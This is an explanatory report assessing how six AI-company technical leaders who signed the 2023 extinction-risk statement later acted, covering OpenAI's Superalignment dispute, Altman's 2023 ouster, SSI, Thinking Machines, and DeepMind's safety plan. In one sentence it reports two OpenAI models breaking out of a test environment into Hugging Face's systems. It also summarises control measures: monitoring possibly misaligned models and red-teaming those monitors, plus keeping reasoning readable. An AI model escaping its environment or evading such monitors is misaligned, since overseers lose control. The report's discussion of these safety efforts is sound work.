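# Chief scientists and CTOs who signed the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk

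## What the statement said, who signed it, and which other letters they signed

The Statement on AI Risk is a one-sentence public declaration about the danger AI poses to human survival. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023 with the signatures of several hundred people. Many were professors. Others ran OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and Anthropic (which makes Claude), the companies that were building the most capable AI systems of the day. Executives of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, also signed.

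Six of the signers led technical work at these companies, either then or later. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and Mira Murati its chief technology officer (CTO). Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was its chief AGI scientist. AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do the range of mental work people can, though definitions differ. Jared Kaplan co-founded Anthropic and is now its chief science officer. Kevin Scott was Microsoft's CTO and Eric Horvitz its chief scientific officer. People in such posts help decide what a company trains, how much computing power its safety researchers get and when a model is ready for release, so it is easier to compare their conduct with the statement than it would be for a philosopher who signed it.

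### Twenty-two words

The 2023 statement reads, in full, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

Signing the statement commits a person to very little. The statement gives no probability of extinction, so someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could sign alongside someone who thinks it more likely than not, because even a small chance of losing everybody may deserve a global effort. It also doesn't specify a mechanism, so it covers both an AI that escapes its developers' control and a disease that someone engineers with an AI's help. It doesn't call for a pause, mention a law or treaty, or impose any duty on the signer. It calls mitigation a "global priority" without identifying who should do it.

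David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed making the statement a single sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree to it. In its introduction to the *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously, meaning that each of these experts would also know that the others did. Gizmodo (2023) gave a less flattering explanation for the length, which was that the signers stopped agreeing once anyone got to specifics. Both explanations can be true, and under either one the statement shows only the minimum that its signers agree on.

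The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which the six did not sign, went further than the statement itself. Its headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about size. The signers had endorsed a claim about priorities, and someone can want the world to work on two dangers at once without thinking them equally large. In the same release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for guardrails and new institutions, and compared the moment to the conversations among nuclear scientists before the atomic bomb.

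### The six signatures

CAIS wrote in the release that it had verified signers through email confirmation or personal contact. Later signers could fill in a form on the statement's website; CAIS then sent a message to the address they gave and added their names after a delay. These steps checked signers' identities and showed that they meant to sign, but not why. A forged signature from an executive this prominent would not have lasted long anyway, since CIO Dive, a trade publication, counted more than 300 signers at the launch and named Scott.

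The list gives each person's post, and CAIS sorted nearly everyone under one of two labels.

| Signer | Title printed beside the name | CAIS's label |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-Founder and Chief Scientist, OpenAI | AI Scientists |
| Mira Murati | CTO, OpenAI | Other Notable Figures |
| Shane Legg | Chief AGI Scientist and Co-Founder, Google DeepMind | AI Scientists |
| Jared Kaplan | Co-Founder, Anthropic | AI Scientists |
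| Eric Horvitz | Chief Scientific Officer, Microsoft | AI Scientists |
| Kevin Scott | CTO, Microsoft | Other Notable Figures |

These are the titles the signatories held when they signed. Sutskever and Murati both left OpenAI in 2024, but a January 2026 copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* still lists them in their former positions.

Kaplan is the exception because the statement doesn't list him as a technical head. He was chief science officer by July 2026, when he signed another letter with that title. It is unclear when he was appointed, and he may already have held the post in May 2023 but signed only as a founder.

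All six names already appear in a copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* from 31 May 2023, the day after publication. A copy from October 2024 includes later signers, among them Mark Chen, then OpenAI's head of frontiers research and later its chief research officer. His name sits between those of the DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Geoffrey Irving, which are next to each other in the first copy. CAIS evidently inserted new names among the old ones, which is good evidence that Chen's name was missing from the earlier copy and not just further down the list. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, Bill Gates and two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI were added in the same way.

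Two other original signatories could also count as technical heads. John Schulman signed as a co-founder of OpenAI and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, the company Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. Sam McCandlish signed as a co-founder of Anthropic and later became its CTO.

### Who is missing

The October 2024 copy does not list some equally senior people. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the CTO of Google DeepMind, are missing. So are two people from OpenAI: Greg Brockman, its president and Murati's predecessor as CTO, and Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, is also missing. The copy ends at a "Show More" button, so a missing name doesn't quite prove that the person never signed.

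The evidence that LeCun did not sign is firmer. Fast Company Middle East reported that he had not, and CAIS said in its release that leaders from Meta had not. A Meta research scientist and a Meta marketing director later appeared on the list. LeCun has long dismissed the idea that AI might wipe people out, which is consistent with his not signing.

On 30 November 2026, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The essay argues for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men want AI laboratories to agree on such limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability. These proposals are much more specific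 than anything in the 2023 statement. Pachocki also signed a letter in 2026 about AI development outrunning human control. A list of signatories doesn't show why someone is missing from it. They may not have been asked, they may have been travelling, a lawyer may have objected, or they may have disliked one word.

### The charge of self-interest

Critics soon asked why companies would warn the public about their own product. One suspected motive was publicity, since a technology that might end the world must be very powerful, and power appeals to investors and customers. The other was regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to restrain it. A large company can easily afford a licence or an audit that could put a small one out of business, so an incumbent may welcome regulation that keeps newcomers out.

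The circumstances strengthened both suspicions. Gizmodo remarked that technology executives usually tell people not to worry, while the AI business was doing the opposite. In the same month as the statement, Altman had asked Congress, in testimony to a Senate committee, for an agency to regulate AI, and OpenAI had published a post arguing that companies should need a licence to work on superintelligence. The Independent ran an opinion piece titled *The real reason companies are warning that AI is as bad as nuclear war*. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected to hearing about the risks of AI agency from people who had invested billions in the companies concerned. Other critics, including some at Human Rights Watch, complained that speculation about extinction distracted from harm that AI was already doing.

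Hendrycks answered the complaint about distraction for CAIS, saying that bias, misinformation, cyberattacks and weaponisation were urgent risks in their own right and that societies can manage several risks at once. CAIS's best evidence on motives was the list of signers. In its release, CAIS stressed how many of them were philosophers, legal scholars, climate scientists or pandemic specialists. Few of those people stood to make money from a licensing scheme.

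That is a decent defence of the statement as a whole, but not of the six, who all worked for companies with money at stake. Still, signing the 22-word statement is weak evidence for the capture theory, because a company that wants to capture regulation has to push for a particular regulation, and the statement proposes none. OpenAI's licensing proposal is much better evidence. The publicity theory is harder to test, since a sincere person and a cynical one would have signed in the same way.

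### Other letters

By 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, had organised most of the well-known open letters about AI. Its January 2015 letter on research priorities called for more work on making AI robust and beneficial. Later that year, another letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. The Asilomar principles of 2017 were 23 guidelines for AI research, ethics and long-term risk. The anonymous explainer *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that leaders of AI laboratories were among those who agreed to them. Signers of the 2018 pledge on lethal autonomous weapons promised not to take part in building, trading or using such weapons, and asked governments for laws against them.

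The pause letter of March 2023 would have been awkward for a technical head to sign. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Signing it would have meant that Sutskever or Murati was publicly asking their own staff to stop work. Research continued despite the letter. CAIS's statement followed two months later and did not ask for a pause.

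Two documents from 2025 were narrower. "Chain of Thought Monitorability", a paper published in July by researchers from several companies and institutes, concerns the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. People or other programs can read this reasoning for signs that the model is planning something it should not. The paper urges developers to study what keeps the reasoning readable and to avoid training that readability away. The Statement on Superintelligence, released in October, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. It also warned of economic displacement, lost civil liberties and threats to national security, according to Fortune (2025). Its signers accepted a legal ban as the default, a much stronger position than the 2023 statement's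 call to make reducing extinction risk a priority.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Unlike the 2023 statement, it explains how the risk could arise and asks a specific government to act. The signers wrote that companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". Shortly before the letter, two OpenAI models had broken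 out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, which gave the worry about control a concrete example.

The list of signers kept growing, so which of the six appear on it depends on the date. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy saved by a GitHub user on the first day, 28 July, lists 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Kaplan is third, and the other five are not among the named signers. By 2 August, *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) listed Sutskever as a signer, and the letter's website now carries a comment from him. He calls for unprecedented measures, says they work only if countries act together, and warns that "a bad implementation can make things worse."

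The only source for Legg's signature is Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, from 30 July. That article also credits Sutskever with remarks about cybersecurity tests that Dawn Song of Meta wrote. The mistake is easy to make because the website puts each name below its comment, but it means the report on Legg is only probable. Murati, Scott and Horvitz may be among the anonymous signers or the roughly 250 people who joined after the first day. Schulman, the chief scientist of Murati's company, is first on the list.

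The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signers of this letter also held widely differing views. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Schulman valued the letter for establishing common knowledge, the same purpose CAIS had given in 2023, and wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

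According to Willison, Microsoft shepherded *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated 24 July 2026 that 235 companies signed. It defends open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, against possible government restrictions on safety grounds. Because companies rather than individuals signed it, the letter cannot be taken as the view of Scott or Horvitz.

In the table, "not found" means unconfirmed either way. It should not be read as a refusal to sign.

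| Document | What its backers wanted | Which of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Research-priorities letter, 2015 | More research on robust and beneficial AI | Not found for any |
| Autonomous-weapons letter, 2015 | A ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control | Not found for any |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Shared guidelines for research, ethics and long-term risk | Not found for any |
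| Lethal autonomous weapons pledge, 2018 | A personal promise to stay out of such weapons, and laws against them | Not found for any |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six months or more without training systems beyond GPT-4 | Not found for any |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing extinction risk | All six |
| Chain-of-thought monitorability paper, July 2025 | Research into readable model reasoning, and care to preserve it | Authors: not found; endorsers: not found |
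| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | Not found for any |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for international tools to pace automated AI development | Kaplan and Sutskever; Legg by one report; Murati, Scott and Horvitz not found |

### What to compare the signature with

The 2023 statement contains no promise, so no signer can have broken one, but it is still worth asking whether the signers later acted as if they believed it. The most accessible evidence is what each of the six later said about the risk, though this is also the evidence that takes them the least effort to produce. It is at least a record of whether they repeated the warning, sharpened it or quietly dropped it.

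How they use their authority and resources is more telling than their signatures, because those decisions involve sacrifices and signing did not. A technical head can give safety researchers staff and computing power or withhold them, hold back a model that is not ready, or resign.

Support for binding rules, which a company cannot drop when they become inconvenient, also bears directly on the charge of regulatory capture, but only if one looks at which rules a signer supported. Critics predicted support for licences that mostly keep small rivals out, but they would find it harder to explain an executive who backed a law constraining his or her own employer's largest models.

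## Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI

When they signed the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both had real power over how OpenAI handled that risk. Sutskever directed research and sat on the board, which could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Murati, as CTO, had a large say in when models were released to the public. Sutskever was already known for AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program he built with Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton, which showed how much neural networks gain from size and from graphics chips.

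### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, a longtime researcher there. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Shapira's opinion piece from the same month, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, quoted the team's goal, to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Sutskever would make this his core focus. One member called it the "notkilleveryoneism" team. OpenAI's announcement admitted that the company had no way to control a superintelligent AI or stop it from going rogue. It thus named a way AI could cause extinction, which the 2023 statement had not done.

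The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute is the chips and running time used for AI work). Because this amount was fixed, it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more chips. The promise also had no schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team, who said nobody explained whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or a little for three years and most of it in the fourth.

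Kahn spoke to about half a dozen such people, all anonymous, and they agreed that the team never got anything close to 20%. It received a much smaller share of the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed each quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. In December 2023 the team published a paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, as a small-scale version of people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

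Anonymous sources with a grievance should be treated with some caution, but Leike said much the same under his own name. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment, but Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike publicly, thanking him and agreeing that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They argued for rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was building over theoretical work on future ones. That is a serious position, since it is hard to experiment on a model that doesn't exist yet, but it doesn't explain what happened to the 20%.

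The promise had no schedule, so OpenAI could have claimed after ten months that most of the compute was still to come. It could no longer claim this once it disbanded the team, with more than three of the four years left. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the team's work would pass to OpenAI's wider research groups. Kahn reported that the team had about 25 people by then.

Kahn's sources said that Murati was among those who refused the team's requests for chips, and that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals. Neither responded to Kahn. If the sources are right, one signer of the 2023 statement helped to deny chips to the team another signer had set up to deal with the risk. But a CTO has to ration chips among many teams, and the sources didn't say what got the capacity instead. Without that information, it isn't possible to tell whether she undervalued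 the work or faced a shortage that hurt every team.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, when the team lost the one leader with enough standing to argue for its budget. Another said the shortage had existed from the beginning. Press reports said Sutskever kept leading the team remotely that winter, but Kahn's sources denied it and said he had no access to its work. Sutskever formally left OpenAI in May 2024.

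### November 2023

Much of what the public knows about the attempt to remove Altman comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of betraying its nonprofit purpose. The trial, held in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, produced documents from 2023 and sworn recollections of that year's events. The documents are better evidence because nobody could revise them afterwards.

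Sutskever wrote the board a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of sethis executives against each other. On 16 November 2023, Sutskever and three other directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. The board told the public that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) uses trial exhibits to describe what came next. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours about whether he could return. The board replaced her with an outsider, Emmett Shear. More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. Murati's name was first. On 20 November she texted Microsoft's Kevin Scott, another of the six signers in this report, that they were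 close to getting the board to resign. She also told him that Sutskever had signed the letter.

Sutskever told the court that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He said he compiled the memo at the board's request. He also confirmed that the remaining directors had talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and said he was "not excited" about the idea.

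*Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever said he changed sides and backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. If the staff had carried out their threat, Altman would have been running much the same team inside Microsoft, beyond the reach of OpenAI's nonprofit board. Someone who distrusted Altman on safety grounds could reasonably have thought that worse than his return to OpenAI, so the reversal doesn't necessarily show that Sutskever lost his nerve.

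Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he was "creating chaos", but she had wanted him to stay. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification of his dismissal and feared that the company would collapse. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, testified that concerns from Murati and Sutskever had materially advanced the board's own. She sharply criticized Murati's later silence about this: "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow".

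The press reports go further than the testimony. Fortune (2024) repeated a New York Times report that the board had seized on Murati's criticism to force Altman out. Field cited accounts that she gave Sutskever screenshots and records of text messages. Toner and Sutskever both said under oath that Murati influenced the decision, so that claim is fairly well established, even if the one about the screenshots is less so.

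Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Musk's lawyers cited Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Murati and Sutskever now run companies that compete with OpenAI. However, Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI that he put at about $7 billion, so hurting the company in court went against his financial interest. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict concerned Musk's claims against OpenAI and doesn't settle whether Altman had misled his colleagues.

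### How much of it was about safety

The testimony gives only limited support to the popular account, in which Sutskever wanted to go slowly and safely, Altman wanted to go fast, and the board took Sutskever's side. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) still gave that account in August 2026. Toner said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern in Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Murati called her own criticism "completely management related". That fits a list of complaints she wrote for Altman in September 2022, which covers constant panic, shifting priorities and a $100 million revenue target that, she wrote, Altman wanted the company to hit no matter how.

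Directors felt they had not heard the truth about several things, including safety. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication to the board. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* listed the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the red flags behind Altman's dismissal. Field also mentions alleged dishonesty about safety processes, along with an issue unrelated to safety, Altman's ownership of OpenAI's startup fund.

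Altman's removal was mostly about candour, and none of the reported testimony describes the directors voting to stop a particular dangerous model. But a board that cannot trust what its chief executive says about a safety review cannot supervise safety either. Sutskever made roughly this connection on the stand. He testified that Altman's behaviour did not help with "any grand goal", and he counted building AGI safely among those goals. His vote is decent evidence that he considered control of the company a serious safety matter, but weaker evidence that he expected a catastrophe soon.

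### The safety review that Murati checked

The most specific episode in the testimony concerns OpenAI's deployment safety board, which was separate from the board of directors. It reviewed models for safety before release, a process in which Microsoft also had a part. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports Murati's account from a video deposition played on 6 May 2026. She said Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new GPT model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, he had been telling the truth, she answered "No".

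She had checked at the time with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. Kwon's account did not match what Altman had told her, so to be safe she made sure the model went through the review.

Altman's general denial of dishonesty covers this episode, but the reports of his testimony don't include his version of the conversation. Murati testified under oath, though her account also makes her look good, and the mismatch she describes could in principle have come from a misunderstanding between Altman and the lawyers. Her own conduct is easier to judge. She had the authority to let the model skip the review, and her boss had given her an excuse to do so, but she sent it through anyway. This is the clearest known case of her using her position for safety. How much it achieved depends on what the reviewers found, which is not in the reported testimony.

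Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, while it was planning to become a for-profit company. When Fortune asked about her departure, a spokesperson pointed to a post by Altman. Nothing in her reported testimony suggests she resigned over safety.

### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company is named after its only intended product, and Sutskever said he would build no others on the way to superintelligence. Fortune (2024) reported at the launch that the founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?* quotes an exchange in which Sutskever said he meant safe as in nuclear safety, as opposed to the "trust and safety" work of internet companies, which is mostly content moderation.

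Under this plan, SSI has nothing to sell, so it has no launch date to meet and no reason to take resources from its safety researchers for a product. But it still plans to build what the 2023 statement warned about, and to do so quickly. Fortune (2025) quoted the company's website, where SSI promised to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead of them throughout. Outsiders cannot check whether safety stays ahead if the company releases and publishes nothing.

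Sutskever later softened the plan. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had come to put more weight on releasing AI incrementally and in advance, because people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI until they see it. He said that even a company heading straight for superintelligence would release it gradually, though he still saw an advantage in staying out of day-to-day market competition. The shift brought him closer to what Altman and Brockman had told Leike, that developers learn about safety from real systems and tight feedback.

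In the same interview he argued that the field was returning to an "age of research". *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, summarised his argument that companies had improved models from 2020 to 2025 mainly by making them bigger, and that more data and chips would still help but were unlikely to bring such large improvements again. He thought today's models generalise far worse than people do. On that view, a small laboratory with better ideas could catch up with much larger ones.

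On 27 July 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, announced an investment in SSI and a deal to increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cited a Bloomberg estimate of several billion dollars, and Globes put the sum at about $5 billion. Nvidia said it had seen SSI's secret research and that SSI had reached significant milestones. Nvidia invests in SSI and supplies it, so its assessment is not independent. The milestones it praised concerned progress towards superintelligence in general.

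Within a week of that announcement, Sutskever had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Taking ten times the compute while asking governments for a way to slow everyone down is consistent with his view that only joint action by countries works. A company that wanted to keep racing until somebody stopped the race would do the same, so it is hard for outsiders to tell the two motives apart.

SiliconANGLE noted at the time of the deal that SSI had released no notable models or papers, and a month later 机器之心 found no public research results at all. An investor, Gavin Baker, then said that a first model was days away. Globes relayed speculation that the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, could keep changing as it read new documents. If so, SSI has taken on a difficult safety problem, because the model would keep changing after its pre-release tests. The experts Globes cited thought SSI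 might have solved this, but they had no public evidence. No news of a release surfaced between September and early December 2026, though there may have been a private one. SSI has published no known safety research in the two and a half years since Sutskever left OpenAI, which published some alignment research but gave too few resources to the team doing it.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati took nearly the opposite route with Thinking Machines Lab, which aims to give customers powerful models they can modify. In June 2026 she made her first major public appearance in 18 months. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reported her argument that the AI industry has too few structural checks. Her own experience at OpenAI illustrates the problem, since the safety review there depended on one executive doubting another's word and asking a third.

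Thinking Machines set out its wider thinking the next month in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. The company starts from the observation that much of what a cook or a shopkeeper knows is local, constantly changing and unwritten. The economist Friedrich Hayek used this point to explain why central planning fails however clever the planners are, and Thinking Machines applies it to an AI that one company trains in one place and then freezes. Chess and mathematics are exceptions because the goal is fixed and everyone can see the rules. In most other work, the company argues, AI has to learn continually from the people doing the job, which calls for many AIs that differ as much as those people do.

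The second half of the essay makes the same case about values. A few laboratories now decide how AI behaves, and each uses its last model to help train and grade the next, so the same character passes from model to model. Thinking Machines warns that this makes even a well-meaning laboratory "a locus of power to be captured". The danger grows if AI does most of the valuable work. Governments and companies have had to take some care of ordinary people because they depended on their labour and taxes, and they would have less reason to do so if they no longer needed either.

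The danger here is concentrated power, which leaves people alive but without influence, and extinction isn't mentioned. This is compatible with the statement Murati signed in 2023, since a person can fear both, but the remedies conflict. Someone worried mainly about concentrated power wants to spread control of AI widely, while someone worried about an engineered pandemic wants few people to have AI that could help with one.

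Thinking Machines argues that written instructions change only the surface of a model's behaviour, and that a central model that let instructions change its core behaviour would be open to endless attacks. It concludes that users should be able to train the weights themselves. But anyone who can retrain a model's values can also remove its safeguards, and the company admits that the power to shape a model deeply can be used for harm. It quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the useful and harmful sides of technology lie too close together to separate. The company proposes to give people stronger tools and pursue research on models that are safer without taking ownership away from users.

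That is a reasonable research aim, but it comes with no method, and the analogy with markets is weakest here. Markets work partly because a bad shop can fail without ruining the town. A system of many AIs may well recover from a thousand mediocre ones, and it has some protection against a single flaw spreading everywhere, which is an advantage over a world with one dominant model. It has much less protection against one user who retrains a capable model to help make a weapon. Whether Murati's approach lowers the extinction risk described in the statement she signed depends on how dangerous models become before somebody finds a way to keep safeguards in weights that users control.

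## Shane Legg, Google DeepMind, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic

Shane Legg and Jared Kaplan still work at the companies they co-founded, so they have to be judged by their forecasts, the safety plans and rules they put their names to, and what happened when those rules became hard to follow. Neither has left a resignation or courtroom testimony to consider.

### Legg's forecast

Legg earned his doctorate at IDSIA, an AI institute in Switzerland, and co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In a 2011 interview for LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI, he talked "very candidly" about the risks of AI, according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. He put the chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

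The interviewer also asked about extinction. Legg replied that nobody had a good estimate, and that the chance of it within about a year of human-level AI was maybe 5%, maybe 50%. He called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He also worried that once mainstream researchers took the danger seriously, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

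At the end of 2011, Legg predicted that within eight years there would be a "proto-AGI" with basic sight, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learnt. He was a few years early. DeepMind's Gato, released in 2022, couldn't process sound, but it could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm.

Legg's main forecast has barely changed. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes the two kinds of AGI he now distinguishes. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. In September 2026 he still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面*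 (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. He was disagreeing with OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had said AGI was already here.

Fifty per cent within seventeen years and fifty per cent within two are very different bets, even if they name the same year. To keep the date fixed for so long, Legg must have thought that AI was progressing about as fast as he had expected. (The comparison is a loose one, because "roughly human-level" in 2011 may have been a higher bar than minimal AGI.)

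Legg's view of the danger apparently hasn't changed either. He doesn't seem to have published another number for extinction since 2011. In October 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel that a system with a good understanding of the world and of human ethics could reason about its options before acting, which suggests he thinks the problem is solvable. He has also warned, according to 凤凰网科技, that capabilities must not get ahead of safety. He has become more open to slowing down, and thought it "worth considering" whether companies should slow the release of frontier models without halting research, though they still had to work out how. If the risk is unchanged and the date is only about two years away, the danger is also closer.

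### DeepMind's safety plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025 by Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues, described how DeepMind meant to prevent AI from severely harming humanity. Legg was one of about thirty co-authors, listed near the end among the senior staff. The paper concerns AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, which the co-authors thought plausible by 2030.

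They sort the risks into four areas:

- **Misuse:** a person uses the AI to do harm, for instance to attack a power grid.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly does something its developers did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the AI causes harm without realising it.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes out of the interaction of many people, companies and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

Most of the paper is about misuse and misalignment. The co-authors propose two lines of defence against misalignment, the second of which must work even if the first fails.

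The first is to train a model to have the right goals. This gets hard once people can't tell whether the model's work is good, so the co-authors propose "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge AI. In one version, two copies of a model debate an answer, pointing out flaws in each other's arguments, and a person decides which is right. The developers then train the model on those judgements, with extra effort on unusual situations where it might behave differently.

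For the second line of defence, the developers assume that the training didn't work and treat the model like an employee who might be a spy. They limit what it can access and use other programs to monitor its actions and pass anything suspicious to a person. Testers then play the part of a hostile model and try to get past these safeguards.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security," which Legg co-wrote, presents a research agenda, not a solution. Amplified oversight may not work on a model much more capable than its judges, and the agenda gives little help with structural risks, such as races between companies. It also relies on AI improving without large sudden jumps, so that developers can find problems in weaker models before they matter. If AI speeds up AI research, developers could have very little calendar time to find them.

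Legg also leads DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, which analyses risks from AGI and recommends safety measures. DeepMind doesn't publish the recommendations, so outsiders can't tell whether he has ever advised against a release, or whether the company followed his advice. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published the model card, its report on testing, only some weeks later, which suggests that the company's launch schedule could take priority over its safety procedures. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international pledge on transparency, and Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Legg's role, if any, is unknown.

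In September 2026 Legg became one of three heads of the new DeepMind Institute, with Demis Hassabis and Google's James Manyika. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) describes its remit as what comes after AGI, from safety to giving everyone a stake in AI-driven growth. One of the institute's first essays, by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, criticised OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a worrying decline in how well people can follow its reasoning. Legg shares this concern and co-authored the 2025 monitorability paper. Shah and Dragan thought competition weakens the incentive to keep reasoning readable and that regulation could help. Their point is fair, though it is easy to make about a competitor's model.

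### Kaplan and the Responsible Scaling Policy

Kaplan, a physicist, became known for the scaling laws that he and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. They found that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, falls smoothly as developers add data, parameters and compute. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by roughly a tenth.

Kaplan has had more formal power over safety than Legg. In October 2024 Anthropic made him its Responsible Scaling Officer, succeeding Sam McCandlish. The officer oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules on the safeguards required for training and releasing stronger models. He approves training and release decisions after reviewing tests of a model's capabilities and safeguards, interprets the policy where it is unclear, handles reports of violations, and proposes changes to the board. He and the chief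 executive, Dario Amodei, jointly approve the largest decisions.

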